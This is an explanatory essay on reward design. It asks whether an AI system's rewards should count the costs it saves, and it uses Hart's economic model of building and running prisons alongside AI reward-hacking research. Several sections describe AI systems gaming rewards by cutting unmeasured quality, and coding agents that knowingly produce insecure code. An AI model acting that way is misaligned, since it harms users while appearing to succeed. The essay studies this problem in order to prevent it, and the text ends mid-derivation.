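# Combined or separate rewards when an AI system can save costs by harming what nobody measures

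## What is a cost-saving shortcut, and why can a reward miss its harm?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and the policy is what the trained system does in each situation. Designers often include costs in the reward function, such as computing time, money or staff hours, so training favours behaviour that lowers them. Some of that behaviour lowers costs by taking away something that users value but the reward does not count. Such a change is a cost-saving shortcut, and the loss to users is its harm.

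Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal of training as a search for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the system takes, and $R$ is the reward function. The designer's goals can affect training only through $R$. If two policies earn the same total reward, training does not favour either, even if they treat the people who depend on the result very differently. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. A shortcut that training has reinforced is one form of reward hacking.

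Most reward functions in use have several terms, or reward components. In *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, an agent gets 10 points for a success, loses 10 for a failure, and loses 0.5 for an invalid action. A length penalty starts once a response passes half the permitted length and rises to 1 point at the limit, so a long correct answer still scores far higher than a short wrong one. When a designer only adds the components together, as here, they still form one combined reward.

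Large developers do much the same. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model's training on reasoning and agent tasks used an outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant with a weaker length penalty to see what longer reasoning could achieve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an accuracy check plus a length penalty as the typical reward when designers want shorter answers.

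There are strong reasons to count costs. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and more tokens mean higher bills and longer waits. In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on real software issues. Before training, one of their models solved 57.2% of the tasks in a standard test set and used 2.9 million tokens per task. Training it with a common method that lacked their efficiency terms raised its success rate to 59.2%, but also raised its token use to 5.2 million per task. With the efficiency terms, the model solved 60.6% of the tasks and used 2.7 million tokens per task. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) mention one student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

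### Three ways to spend less

Li and colleagues give a good example of a harmless saving. They compared successful attempts at the same task and found large differences in token use. Some of the excess was waste, such as repeated tool calls and erroneous commands, and nobody loses anything when an agent stops doing that. However, they measured quality only by whether the code passed every test for the task. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the program harder to maintain counts as a full success, so the results show only that the saving does no harm the tests can detect.

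Productive effort lowers later costs and also raises the benefit. For example, a programmer who spends an extra day fixing a slow database query gets a service that needs fewer servers and responds faster.

A shortcut lowers both the cost and the benefit. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a near example at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code, attributed a decline in its performance on complex engineering tasks to two design changes meant to save tokens and time. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to a middle level. People chose those settings, so the case doesn't show what training does by itself. It does illustrate the problem, because someone who looked only at token use would have seen an improvement.

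### The online service

Suppose a company asks an AI system to build an online booking service that must run for a year. (The example and its figures are invented.) The AI starts from a template that already includes nightly backups and input checks (code that rejects malformed or malicious entries before they reach the database).

The builder can make either or both of two changes. The first is to design the data storage carefully, which costs 5,000 dollars in extra computing during the build, cuts the year's running costs by 20,000, and gives users a faster service worth 10,000 to them. The second is to remove the backups and the input checks, which costs 1,000 dollars in work and saves 15,000 in running costs, but exposes users to losses. Suppose a year without backups carries a 2% chance of losing records worth a million dollars, and a year without input checks carries a 10% chance of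 a theft that costs users 200,000. The expected loss is then 20,000 dollars from each risk, or 40,000 in total.

If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither happens during the year is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. So in roughly seven years out of eight, the accounts would show a saving of 15,000 dollars and no loss.

The company now has to decide what the builder answers for. With separate rewards, the builder's reward covers the build alone, and whoever runs the service answers for the running costs. With a combined reward, one policy answers for both. Write $A$ for the value of a service that passes its acceptance tests, $K$ for the cost of the build and $C$ for the cost of running it:

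$$R_{\text{build}}=A-K \qquad\qquad R_{\text{combined}}=A-K-C$$

The total value to the company and its users is $A-K-C+B$, where $B$ stands for the benefits to users that the acceptance tests do not capture. $B$ appears in neither reward. The two changes then have these effects, in thousands of dollars:

| Change | Build-only reward | Combined reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful storage design | −5 | +15 | +25 |
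| Dropping backups and input checks | −1 | +14 | −26 |

A builder that is responsible only for the build has no reason to make either change. With the combined reward it has reason to make both, and the good change earns barely more than the bad one. Together the changes lower total value by 1,000 dollars, so separate rewards are slightly better. If the expected loss to users were 30,000 dollars instead of 40,000, the combined reward would be better by 9,000 dollars. The better arrangement depends on how much productive effort and how much harm the combined reward encourages. The economist Oliver Hart analysed the same choice for firms that build public facilities and may also run them.

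The weight on savings is the share of each saved dollar that counts toward the builder's reward. It is zero in the first formula and one in the second, but it can also be anything in between.

The template already includes the backups and checks, so removing them raises $K$ slightly. If the builder had to write the input checks itself, leaving them out would lower $K$, and even the build-only reward would favour that shortcut. Separating the rewards removes only the incentive that comes from running costs.

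### All that is measured and all that people value

A "combined" reward covers all the measured terms, but in the example the users' losses are not measured. The name can therefore wrongly suggest that the reward covers everything that matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this gap mathematically. People in their model value $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, put the freed resources into an attribute that the reward does count, and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled. In the booking service,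 the builder could still save money as long as any was being spent on backups.

The theorem describes the end point of optimisation, when no remaining change would help everybody. Results can look much better before then. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's numerical example, people gain at first, then the gains level off and turn into losses. An early improvement under a combined reward is therefore weak evidence that further savings will be as benign.

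Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the system divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers $K$ of them ($K$ is a count here, not the build cost above), and that the system has partly adopted the designer's real aims. Under these assumptions, the dimensions outside the evaluation get too little effort, though not necessarily none.

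They expect the gap to widen as systems get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions and twenty bring 210, and evaluators are unlikely to keep up. They assume this growth in their model and don't measure it, so their claim that the gap will widen is more believable than the rate.

Listing everything that people value would not be enough either, since the outcome also depends on how the reward combines the terms. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to a system whose objective includes all the attributes that humans care about, and still finds conditions under which the outcome is catastrophic.

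*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every contingency. A designer may leave a term out because they did not think of it, because working it out would take too much effort, or because nobody knows how to turn it into a reward that a system can learn from. Contracts have a similar difficulty with facts that both parties can observe but cannot prove to a court.

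### Four cases of visibility

The booking service can harm its users in ways that differ in who notices the harm, and when.

Suppose first that the builder rents too few servers, and requests fail at busy hours. The server logs count every failure, so the designer can subtract failures from the reward. This harm is scorable, meaning that it can be measured reliably enough to train on. Wrong answers are a similar harm when a model is trained to give short answers. *HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening the reasoning of language models, starts from the observation that a naive length penalty encourages very short, wrong answers. Where a program can check the answer, the designer can withhold the reward from every wrong one.

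Suppose that the builder replaces the help desk with canned replies. Anyone who reads twenty of the exchanges can tell that customers leave without help, but a dependable score is hard to construct. If the designer counts how many customers do not write again, replies that make people give up will score well. Harm like this is visible but unscorable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a similar example from driving, where a designer can reasonably reward a fast arrival without a crash but will struggle to reward consideration for other drivers. Which harms are unscorable can change. For general tasks, DeepSeek has a model grade responses against written criteria for each prompt, to try to turn a reader's judgement into a score. Whether that makes the harm scorable depends on how accurate the grades remain once a system trains against them.

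The missing backups do no harm until a disk fails, and by then training may be long over. People made a similar choice at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, and the harm appeared only when the centre had a fire. According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, the fire took down 96 government systems, 95 of which had backups. The other, a shared government drive, permanently lost 858 terabytes. An unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* said the drive had no backup because of its large capacity. It is unclear whether anyone was trying to save money.

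The missing input checks can lead to harm that nobody ever notices. For example, an attacker could copy customer records through a booking form without leaving anything unusual in the logs, and the customers might never connect a later fraud with the service. This is unseen harm, which the reward doesn't measure and the people in charge don't detect when it matters.

Code with this kind of flaw is common. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions called for working software without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked for both. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but none produced code that was both working and secure for more than 25.1%. A customer who tested only whether the software worked would have accepted most of it.

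*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) studied software that people had agents write for them and found that users without security training are badly placed to catch such flaws. The agents explicitly recognised risks and produced insecure code anyway, so an agent that knows about a danger does not necessarily act on it. Neither study shows that the agents left out protections to save anything. They may have left them out simply because nobody asked for them.

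Whether a harm can be scored depends as much on the available checks as on the shortcut. The benchmark's hidden security tests make it possible to score some flaws that would otherwise go unseen. A company could do the same for backups by restoring the service from a copy every month and scoring the result, which would expose a missing backup before a disk fails.

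## What does contract economics say about combining or separating rewards?

A government that orders a prison can specify the number of cells, but not every decision the builder will make. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, argues that how a government organises the work matters because of these gaps. With a complete contract, the government could reach any goal by specifying it at the start, whoever owned the prison.

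Hart applies this idea to public-private partnerships, in which one private party both builds a public facility and runs it. Under conventional provision, the government hires a builder first and someone else to run the facility later. The company with the booking service faced the same choice. Hart assumes that private firms do the work either way, so the comparison doesn't involve public ownership.

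### The prison and the electric fence

The government and the builder sign a contract at date 0, the prison opens at date 1, and it operates until date 2. During construction the builder can make two kinds of investment that the contract neither requires nor forbids. Productive effort, $i$, could make the building more pleasant, airier and easier to run. Hart's example of a shortcut, $e$, is an electric fence. It makes escapes less likely, so the operator can hire fewer guards, but it "may not be what the government had in mind".

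Hart writes the benefit to society, $B$, and the cost of running the prison, $C$, as

$$B=B_0+\beta(i)-b(e)\qquad\qquad C=C_0-\gamma(i)-c(e)$$

$B_0$ and $C_0$ are the benefit and running cost of a basic prison. Productive effort adds $\beta$ to the benefit and saves $\gamma$ in running costs, while the shortcut causes harm $b$ and saves $c$. All four grow with effort, but each extra dollar adds less to $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $c$ than the one before. The builder spends $i+e$ in total. The operator can see what the builder did and knows what the prison will cost to run, but nobody can prove either in court, so a contract cannot make payments depend on them.

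If the government could choose both investments itself, it would maximise $B-C-i-e$. It would raise productive effort until the last dollar brought exactly one dollar in benefits and savings together. With a prime for the effect of one more dollar, that means

$$\beta'(i^*)+\gamma'(i^*)=1$$

Hart assumes $c'(0)-b'(0)<1$ for the shortcut, which means that even the first dollar spent on it returns less than a dollar once the harm is subtracted. The ideal prison therefore has no fence, and the ideal spending on the shortcut is zero ($e^*=0$).

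With separate contracts, the builder gets a fixed price $P_0$ and keeps $P_0-i-e$. Any effort reduces what he keeps, so he chooses $i=e=0$ and builds the cheapest prison the contract allows. Operators then compete to run it, and the government pays the winner his running cost. A better building would have lowered that payment, but the builder would have gained nothing from the saving, and he has no reason to install the fence either. Separate contracts therefore lead to too little productive effort and no use of the shortcut, which is the right amount.

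With a combined contract, the government pays one price $P$ for building and running the prison, and the builder bears the running cost. He keeps

$$P-C_0+\gamma(i)+c(e)-i-e$$

and does best where

$$\gamma'(\hat\imath)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad c'(\hat e)=1$$

The savings $\gamma$ and $c$ enter his payoff in the same way, so a contract that rewards him for making the building cheaper to run also rewards him for building the fence. He keeps spending on each until another dollar saves only a dollar. He builds the fence because he ignores $b$. He also ignores $\beta$, so his productive effort is still below the ideal, though higher than under separate contracts.

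If enough builders compete, the price falls to the winner's costs, so the government keeps the savings and society bears the harm. Compared with separate contracts, the combined contract is better when

$$\beta(\hat\imath)+\gamma(\hat\imath)-\hat\imath\;>\;b(\hat e)+\hat e-c(\hat e)$$

The left side is the value that productive effort adds. The right side is the shortcut's harm plus its cost, minus what it saves. Hart advises checking whether the quality of the building or of the service is easier to specify.

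### An illustration with numbers

Hart leaves the functions general. For an invented illustration, take

$$\beta(i)=\gamma(i)=2\sqrt{i}\qquad c(e)=3e-e^2\qquad b(e)=\theta e$$

$\theta$ is the harm from each unit of the shortcut. Harm is linear here only to keep the arithmetic short. The formula for $c$ makes sense only up to $e=1.5$, but the builder stops before that point. If $\theta$ is above 2, even the first unit of the shortcut is wasteful.

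In the ideal case, $2/\sqrt{i}=1$, so $i=4$. With a combined contract, the builder sets $1/\sqrt{i}=1$ and $3-2e=1$, so $i=1$ and $e=1$. Measured from the basic prison's value of $B_0-C_0$, the results are:

| Arrangement | Productive effort | Shortcut | Running costs saved | Change in benefit | Spent on effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Separate contracts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
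| Combined contract | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 − θ | 2 | 4 − θ |

The combined contract is better as long as $\theta$ is below 4, even though it always leads to the shortcut. With $\theta=3$, the fence destroys 2 in net value, but productive effort adds 3. With $\theta=5$, the fence destroys 4, which is more than productive effort adds, so the government would have done better with the basic prison.

Running costs fall by 4 in both the ideal case and under the combined contract, so someone who looked only at running costs could not tell the two prisons apart. The prison with the fence is also cheaper to build. A bidder who planned the ideal prison would need a price of $C_0$ to cover building effort and operation, while one who planned the fence could ask for $C_0-2$. Even a bidder who copied the second plan and left out only the fence would need $C_0-1$, so the bidder who planned the fence would win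 the tender, all else equal.

The threshold of 4 depends on the chosen functions. If productive effort saved the same amount of money but brought society no other benefit ($\beta=0$), the combined contract would yield $2-\theta$. This is negative for every $\theta$ above 2, and separate contracts would always be better. The case for combining in this example therefore depends on a benefit that the builder provides unintentionally.

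### Students play the model for money

*Public–private partnerships versus traditional procurement* (Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz, 2013) tested Hart's model in a laboratory. Kusterer's doctoral dissertation, *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (2014), gives a fuller account. It covers 400 students at the University of Cologne, 176 of whom took part in the main comparison.

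One student in each group played the government. With the combined contract, three others bid to build and run a facility. With separate contracts, three builders and three operators bid for their own parts of the work. The winning builder then decided whether to make each of two investments, productive effort and a shortcut, which cost 4 units each. Each investment cut the running cost, initially 24, by 12. Productive effort also raised the government's benefit from 48 to 60, while the shortcut lowered it by 12. The instructions called the investments "investment A" and "investment B", and all the students could see how each affected everyone's earnings. Each arrangement had 16 groups, and each group played 20 rounds.

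The ideal choice, productive effort alone, would have produced a total surplus of 44. Self-interested builders should make both investments under a combined contract, for a surplus of 40, and neither under separate contracts, for a surplus of 24. The students did this:

| | Combined, all rounds | Separate, all rounds | Combined, last round | Separate, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose productive effort | 98.8% | 49.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
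| Chose the shortcut | 95.0% | 2.5% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Average total surplus | 39.95 | 33.71 | 40.25 | 25.25 |

The combined contract raised both kinds of effort, as Hart's model predicts, and the differences over all rounds were statistically significant. Students took the shortcut almost every time it paid, although they knew it cost the student playing the government 12 units.

Competition made it hard for them to do otherwise. A contractor's total costs were 8 with both investments and 16 with productive effort alone, which was the ideal choice. Three quarters of the winning bids were below 16, so most winners would have lost money by choosing productive effort alone. As in the illustration, a bidder who wanted to avoid the shortcut had to ask for a higher price.

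Under separate contracts, builders behaved much better than the model predicts until the last round. They made the ideal choice in 48.4% of all cases, at their own expense. Kusterer attributes this to an exchange of favours. The students playing the government often passed over the cheapest bid, and when they did, the builder made the ideal choice 66% of the time. In the last round, when there was no future business to protect, 15 of the 16 builders invested in nothing. Separate contracts can therefore lead to productive effort if the builder expects to be hired again and the government can see what it got. Hart's model doesn't include this effect because it covers only a single project.

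The experiment tested only one set of payoffs, in which the combined contract should win. The shortcut destroyed 4 units of surplus, and productive effort created 20. If both groups had behaved as the model predicts, the combined contract would have stayed ahead until the shortcut's harm rose from the 12 units used in the experiment to 28. With the students' actual average behaviour over all rounds, it would have lost its lead at about 19, assuming that greater harm did not change what they did. The researchers expect separate contracts to win in the laboratory when the theory favours them, but they did not test this. Their results are good evidence that the contract changes the builder's choices, but little evidence of how often each contract would be better in real projects.

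### A combined contract can still separate the builder from the costs

Hart treats the party who builds and runs the prison as one decision-maker. Real partnerships usually involve several firms, since few are good at both building and running prisons. If the builder holds the main contract and hires an operator, it has to pay the operator's costs, so in theory its incentives stay the same. Hart adds that the government could just as well contract with the operator, who would hire a builder.

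If the operator pays the builder a fixed price in that reverse arrangement, the builder again gains nothing from lower running costs, and the theory predicts no effort of either kind, as with separate contracts. The other 224 students in the experiment played these two versions. When the builder held the main contract, builders chose productive effort 85.9% of the time and the shortcut 75.6% of the time. When the operator held it, the figures were 28.4% and 14.4%, and in the last round no builder made either investment. The incentives depend on whether the person who makes the building decisions bears the running costs, which a single contract with the government does not guarantee.

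Builders' goodwill toward their employer did little to protect the public when the employer was an operator. A builder hired directly by the government repaid a generous price with productive effort, which helped the government. A builder hired by an operator repaid the operator, who profited from the shortcut as well as from productive effort. When operators passed over the cheapest builder, the one they chose combined productive effort with the shortcut in 35.6% of cases and made productive effort alone in only 23.7%.

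Greco (2012), in *Imperfect Bundling in Public-Private Partnerships*, models a partnership whose members cannot write complete contracts with each other either. A builder and an operator set up a joint company and divide its profit. The builder chooses the quality of the facility, $a$, and the operator chooses how hard to work on cutting costs, $u$, which can reduce the benefit to society. Write $\sigma$ for the builder's share of the profit and $1+\delta$ for the running costs that each unit of quality saves. The numbers $k$ and $d$ set how quickly further effort becomes burdensome. (Some of these letters replace Greco's, to avoid a clash with Hart's.) The two then choose

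$$a=\frac{\sigma(1+\delta)-1}{k}\qquad\qquad u=\frac{1-\sigma}{d}$$

with $a=0$ if the first expression is negative. A single firm that did both jobs would choose $a=\delta/k$ and $u=1/d$. For example, let $k=d=\delta=1$, so that the single firm would choose 1 for each. The partners' joint profit is highest when the builder has 80% of it, and they then choose $a=0.6$ and $u=0.2$. Splitting the profit weakens both kinds of effort, because each partner pays for all of his own effort and gets only part of the saving.

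The weaker incentive to cut costs can be good for society when the cuts do harm, but the loss of quality is bad. Greco finds that private partners always give the builder a smaller share than is best for society, because they ignore the public's benefit from quality. He suggests that governments require a minimum share for the builder.

In his model the partnership is never worse for society than separate contracts, which seems to contradict Hart. But the operator makes the harmful cuts in this model. Under his own fixed-price contract he keeps everything he saves and already cuts too much, so separating him from the builder does not help. In Hart's fence example, the builder makes the decision, and under separate contracts someone else would get the savings. Separate contracts therefore prevent a shortcut only when the person who could take it would not profit from it.

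### Simplifications in Hart's model

Hart himself calls the model "very preliminary", and he points out several things that could change the comparison.

The first concerns how much freedom the builder has. Hart assumes that the combined contract constrains the building as tightly as the separate one does. In practice, people often praise partnerships because the government doesn't have to specify the building and can concentrate on the service. That gives the builder more room to cut back on productive effort, and the loss could outweigh the benefit of the combined contract's better incentive.

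The government may also be able to reward savings without a combined contract, by making the builder's payment depend on the price it later pays the operator. The builder would then have a reason to lower running costs. Hart replies that a court may be unable to verify this price, and that a partnership achieves much the same result anyway. If a court can verify the price, the builder again has a reason to build the fence as well as a reason to build well.

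The model also ends at date 2, so it does not cover how long the contract should last or who should own the prison afterwards. This omission matters for harm that takes a long time to appear. An operator has a reason to avoid a cheap roof only if it will still be responsible when the roof starts to leak.

In Hart's model, the operator knows what the prison will cost to run. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Public-private Partnerships Versus Traditional Procurement*, consider a contractor who can gather private information about the future cost of adapting the service to new circumstances. Combining the jobs changes the contractor's incentives both to gather this information and to innovate, so a government's best choice can depend on how valuable such adaptations might be.

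### Does the theory give any real guidance?

One objection to Hart is that incomplete contracts may be less limiting than he assumes. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) show that people who cannot describe future events in advance may still be able to write an optimal contract by basing it on payoffs instead of physical events, provided that they can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. Maskin and Tirole say that most models of incomplete contracts they know of satisfy the conditions for this result, but they also give examples that do not.

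Under this result, the parties do no worse than if they could have described the events, but they may still do worse than with a contract that covers every contingency, as Maskin (2002) explains in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. Hart's prison example depends mainly on what a court can verify, so the builder's incentives would remain even if everyone had thought of electric fences beforehand. The objection is stronger against any claim that one of Hart's two contracts must be the best available, because he compares two simple arrangements and does not rule out a more sophisticated contract that beats both.

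Dagdeviren and Robertson (2013) make a more practical criticism in *A critical assessment of the incomplete contracts theory for private participation*. In the manuscript of the article, they claim that the theory "provides no guidance on efficient forms of ownership for public services", and they name Hart's 2003 paper among those they criticize. In the abstract, they claim only that it provides no uniform guidance. Their evidence is a five-year contract under which a private company, Aqua Vitens Rand, managed Ghana's urban water supply from 2006.

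The contract went badly. It required the company to cut the share of water that was lost or unpaid for by at least five per cent a year, but it did not state the starting level. Four years later the two sides still had not agreed on one. The company also broke water-quality standards, and the government's side never imposed a penalty. Fines applied only after breaches on two consecutive days, and the company did not supply data detailed enough to establish that. The contract had no fine for failing to report, and it let the company propose its own penalty for missing the target on lost water.

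Dagdeviren and Robertson argue that unforeseeable events had little to do with these gaps, since the public authorities could have measured the losses first and fixed the penalties in advance. Managers at the state water company said that the negotiators had left some terms open on purpose to avoid later disputes, and that politicians had rushed the contract through. Private participation was expected to bring in more than 100 million dollars in World Bank grants. On this account, the theory is wrong about what makes contracts incomplete.

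Ghana is a poor test of Hart's choice between combined and separate contracts, though. The private company did not build the water system, and the state company remained responsible for investment, so the contract did not combine the two jobs. Much of the article is about whether private managers have better incentives than public ones. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny had taken up that question in 1997, and Hart's 2003 model sets it aside.

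Some of what happened in Ghana fits Hart's reasoning. The company received a guaranteed fee and controlled the accounts from which it paid its costs, so it had little reason to save, and the unit cost of producing water rose. Hart would expect this from an operator that does not bear the running costs. His model explains the poor water quality less easily, because a company that gains nothing from savings has no reason to take shortcuts to save money. Lack of effort is a more likely cause, but the model has no term for effort in day-to-day operation.

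The theory therefore gives some guidance. Hart's model predicts how both kinds of effort change when the builder bears the running costs, and the laboratory results support that prediction. But the model does not favor one contract in every case, because the better contract depends on the size of the harm. To apply the inequality, a government would need estimates of $\beta$ and $b$, the quantities it finds hardest to measure.

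Hart's model takes as given which facts a court can verify, and this assumption matters wherever the model is applied. In Ghana, the water company had some control over what could be verified, because it supplied the records that would have shown its failures and benefited when they were missing. *A Political Economy of Privatization Contracts* (Dagdeviren and Robertson, 2014), a later article on Ghana and Argentina, concludes that experience and more resources can fix some contractual problems, while others are inherent in the relationship. A government can fix a missing baseline by measuring before it signs, but it is harder to fix a contract in which the party being judged also produces the evidence.

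## How does the choice change when some of the harm can be seen?

A government can rarely make the estimates that Hart's inequality requires, but Hart also draws a simpler rule from his model. Separate contracts suit projects where the government can specify the building well but not the service. A combined contract suits projects where the building is hard to specify but the government can specify the service, or at least has good performance measures for rewarding and penalising the operator.

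Separate contracts lead to too little productive effort, but the government still gets that effort if the contract can specify an airy, easily run building. A combined contract leads to the shortcut, which becomes unprofitable if the contract makes the operator lose money whenever the service gets worse.

In examples he calls "a little speculative", Hart says that prisons and schools are probably easier to specify as buildings than as services. Hospitals may be easier to specify as services, because the buildings are very complex and there may be reasonable measures of how hospitals treat patients.

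*The Simple Micro-Economics of Public-Private Partnerships* (Iossa and Martimort, 2008) describes some evidence that fits his guess about schools. Many of the early British schools built under combined contracts had few windows, poor acoustics and poor air. More windows give pupils more daylight but cost more to maintain, because vandals break them. Local authorities then kept the combined contracts but added more detailed requirements, which improved the buildings.

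Their evidence on prisons is harder to interpret. Britain's National Audit Office reported that innovative designs had reduced the number of staff needed for security and cut overall costs by about 30%. Better sightlines for guards or Hart's electric fence would both have that effect, and we cannot tell from the 30% figure alone which of the two the government bought.

### Charging the builder for part of the harm

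In the invented illustration of Hart's model, the combined contract produced a total of $4-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the harm from each unit of the shortcut. Separate contracts produced 0. If $\theta=6$, the combined contract produces −2, so separate contracts are better.

Suppose the government finds a way to measure some of the harm and charges the builder for a share $m$ of it. The builder now keeps

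$$P-C_0+\gamma(i)+c(e)-i-e-6me$$

Since $c(e)=3e-e^2$, he does best where $3-2e=1+6m$, which gives

$$e=1-3m$$

until the shortcut reaches zero at $m=1/3$. The charge doesn't affect productive effort, which stays at 1 and adds 3 to the total. The shortcut saves $3e-e^2$, costs $e$ and does harm of $6e$, so the combined contract produces

$$3-4e-e^2$$

The charge itself only moves money from the builder to the government, so it doesn't appear in the total.

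| Share of harm charged, $m$ | Shortcut, $e$ | Running costs saved | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.61 | 4.2 | −0.29 |
| 0.12 | 0.64 | 3.51 | 3.84 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.04 | 2.4 | 1.24 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The combined contract becomes better than separate contracts when $m$ is just under 0.12, long before the government can measure all the harm. At that point the builder still uses about two thirds of the original shortcut.

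Such a small share is enough because the government only has to cancel the builder's profit from the shortcut. That profit is highest at the very start, where the shortcut saves 3 per unit and costs 1, leaving him 2 per unit. The harm is 6 per unit, so charging him for a third of it is enough to stop him. If the harm were 20 per unit, charging for a tenth of it would stop the shortcut completely, and the combined contract would already be better at about 0.08.

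The savings in running costs shrink from 4 to 2 while the total rises from −2 to 3, so an official who judged the contract by its running costs would conclude that the charge had made things worse.

The same example illustrates the other half of Hart's rule. If the government can require productive effort of 1 in a separate building contract, separate contracts also produce 3, since the builder still has no reason to install the fence. If it can require 4, separate contracts produce the ideal result of 4. So the choice depends on whether the government is better at specifying productive effort or at measuring harm.

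This calculation assumes that the government can measure the same share of the harm from every shortcut. Suppose instead that the builder has two shortcuts like this one, and the government can measure all the harm from one and none from the other. He drops the measured shortcut and uses the other in full, for a total of −2, so separate contracts are still better. The government measures half the harm on average, but if it could charge for half the harm from each shortcut, the builder would use neither and the total would be 3. The average share of harm measured can therefore be very misleading.

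### Inspecting at random

A government that cannot measure harm continuously can send an inspector now and then. Suppose that it inspects with probability $p$ and fines the builder $F$ for each unit of the shortcut that the inspector finds. The builder expects to pay $pFe$, which has the same effect on a builder who cares only about his average profit as a certain charge of $6me$, with

$$m=\frac{pF}{6}$$

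If the government inspects one prison in ten, a fine of 20 per unit gives $m=1/3$ and stops the shortcut. A fine of about 7.1, slightly more than the harm itself, is enough to make the combined contract better. If the inspector overlooks half the fences, the fine has to double.

The incentive to leave the fence out is also weaker if the inspector sometimes fines builders who haven't put one up, because a builder compares his chance of a fine with and without the fence. If the two chances are equal, even a very large fine gives him no reason to avoid building one.

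The builder must also be able to pay the fine. If any fine above 5 per unit would bankrupt him, inspecting one prison in ten gives an $m$ of only 0.08, and separate contracts remain better. To change that, the government would have to inspect more often, which costs money.

In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study this trade-off for a customer who pays an AI service to write code. The customer can check for free whether the code compiles, and can also pay an expert to review it. In one example, better work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the customer can recognise it only through a review that costs another 1. The two costs add up to the full value of the better work, so the customer gains nothing by asking for it.

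Random reviews reduce the expense, but they leave no best contract, because the customer can always save a little more by reviewing less often and promising a larger payment when a review goes well. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if, for example, the payment after a review can never exceed the payment without one. In practice, such a limit sets a minimum frequency for reviews.

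In the prison illustration, inspections that stop the shortcut raise the total under a combined contract to 3, compared with 0 under separate contracts. If the government inspects one prison in ten, it can spend up to 30 on each inspection before separate contracts become the better choice.

Inspection works like partial measurement only if the charge reaches the builder and depends on the shortcut. If the harm comes to light after the builder has received his final payment and closed his company, $m$ was zero when he made his decision, even if the records are perfect. For the booking service, the builder can be charged for missing backups if a monthly restore test reveals them while the contract is still running. If they are discovered only through a disk failure two years after the contract has ended, he can be charged only if he is still liable.

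Charging for the wrong action can be worse than not charging at all. Suppose the inspectors notice that the prison has become harsher, blame the unusual layout, and charge the builder 1 for each unit of productive effort. He cuts productive effort from 1 to 0.25 but still builds the fence. The contribution from productive effort drops from 3 to 1.75, and the total falls to −3.25, compared with −2 if nobody had measured anything.

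### Does a better building cost more to run?

Hart assumes that productive effort always lowers running costs, but the school windows raise them. Later models of partnerships show that the better contract can depend on this difference.

In Iossa and Martimort's model, the builder chooses how much effort $a$ to put into quality, and the operator chooses how much effort $u$ to put into cutting costs. With some letters changed to avoid clashes, the running cost is

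$$C=C_0-u-ga+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is luck and $g$ is the running cost that each unit of quality saves. For good sightlines in a prison $g$ is positive, and for windows in a school it is negative. Effort costs $a^2/2$ and $u^2/2$. The contractor bears a share $w$ of the running cost, which is the weight on savings. A larger $w$ encourages more effort but also exposes the contractor to more bad luck, and the government has to pay extra for that.

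With separate contracts, the builder receives a fixed price and chooses $a=0$, while the operator chooses $u=w$. A combined contractor also chooses $u=w$. If quality lowers running costs ($g>0$), it sets $a=wg$, and the combined contract is better. If quality raises running costs, it chooses $a=0$, and the two arrangements are equally good.

This conclusion is more favorable to combined contracts than Hart's, because in the model cutting costs harms nobody and quality cannot fall below the basic level. Without that limit, a combined contractor with a negative $g$ would lower quality below the basic level to save money, much as the school builders left out windows.

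Iossa and Martimort then add a noisy index of quality that the contract can reward. Let $v$ be the bonus for each point. Separate builders now choose $a=v$, and combined contractors choose

$$a=v+wg$$

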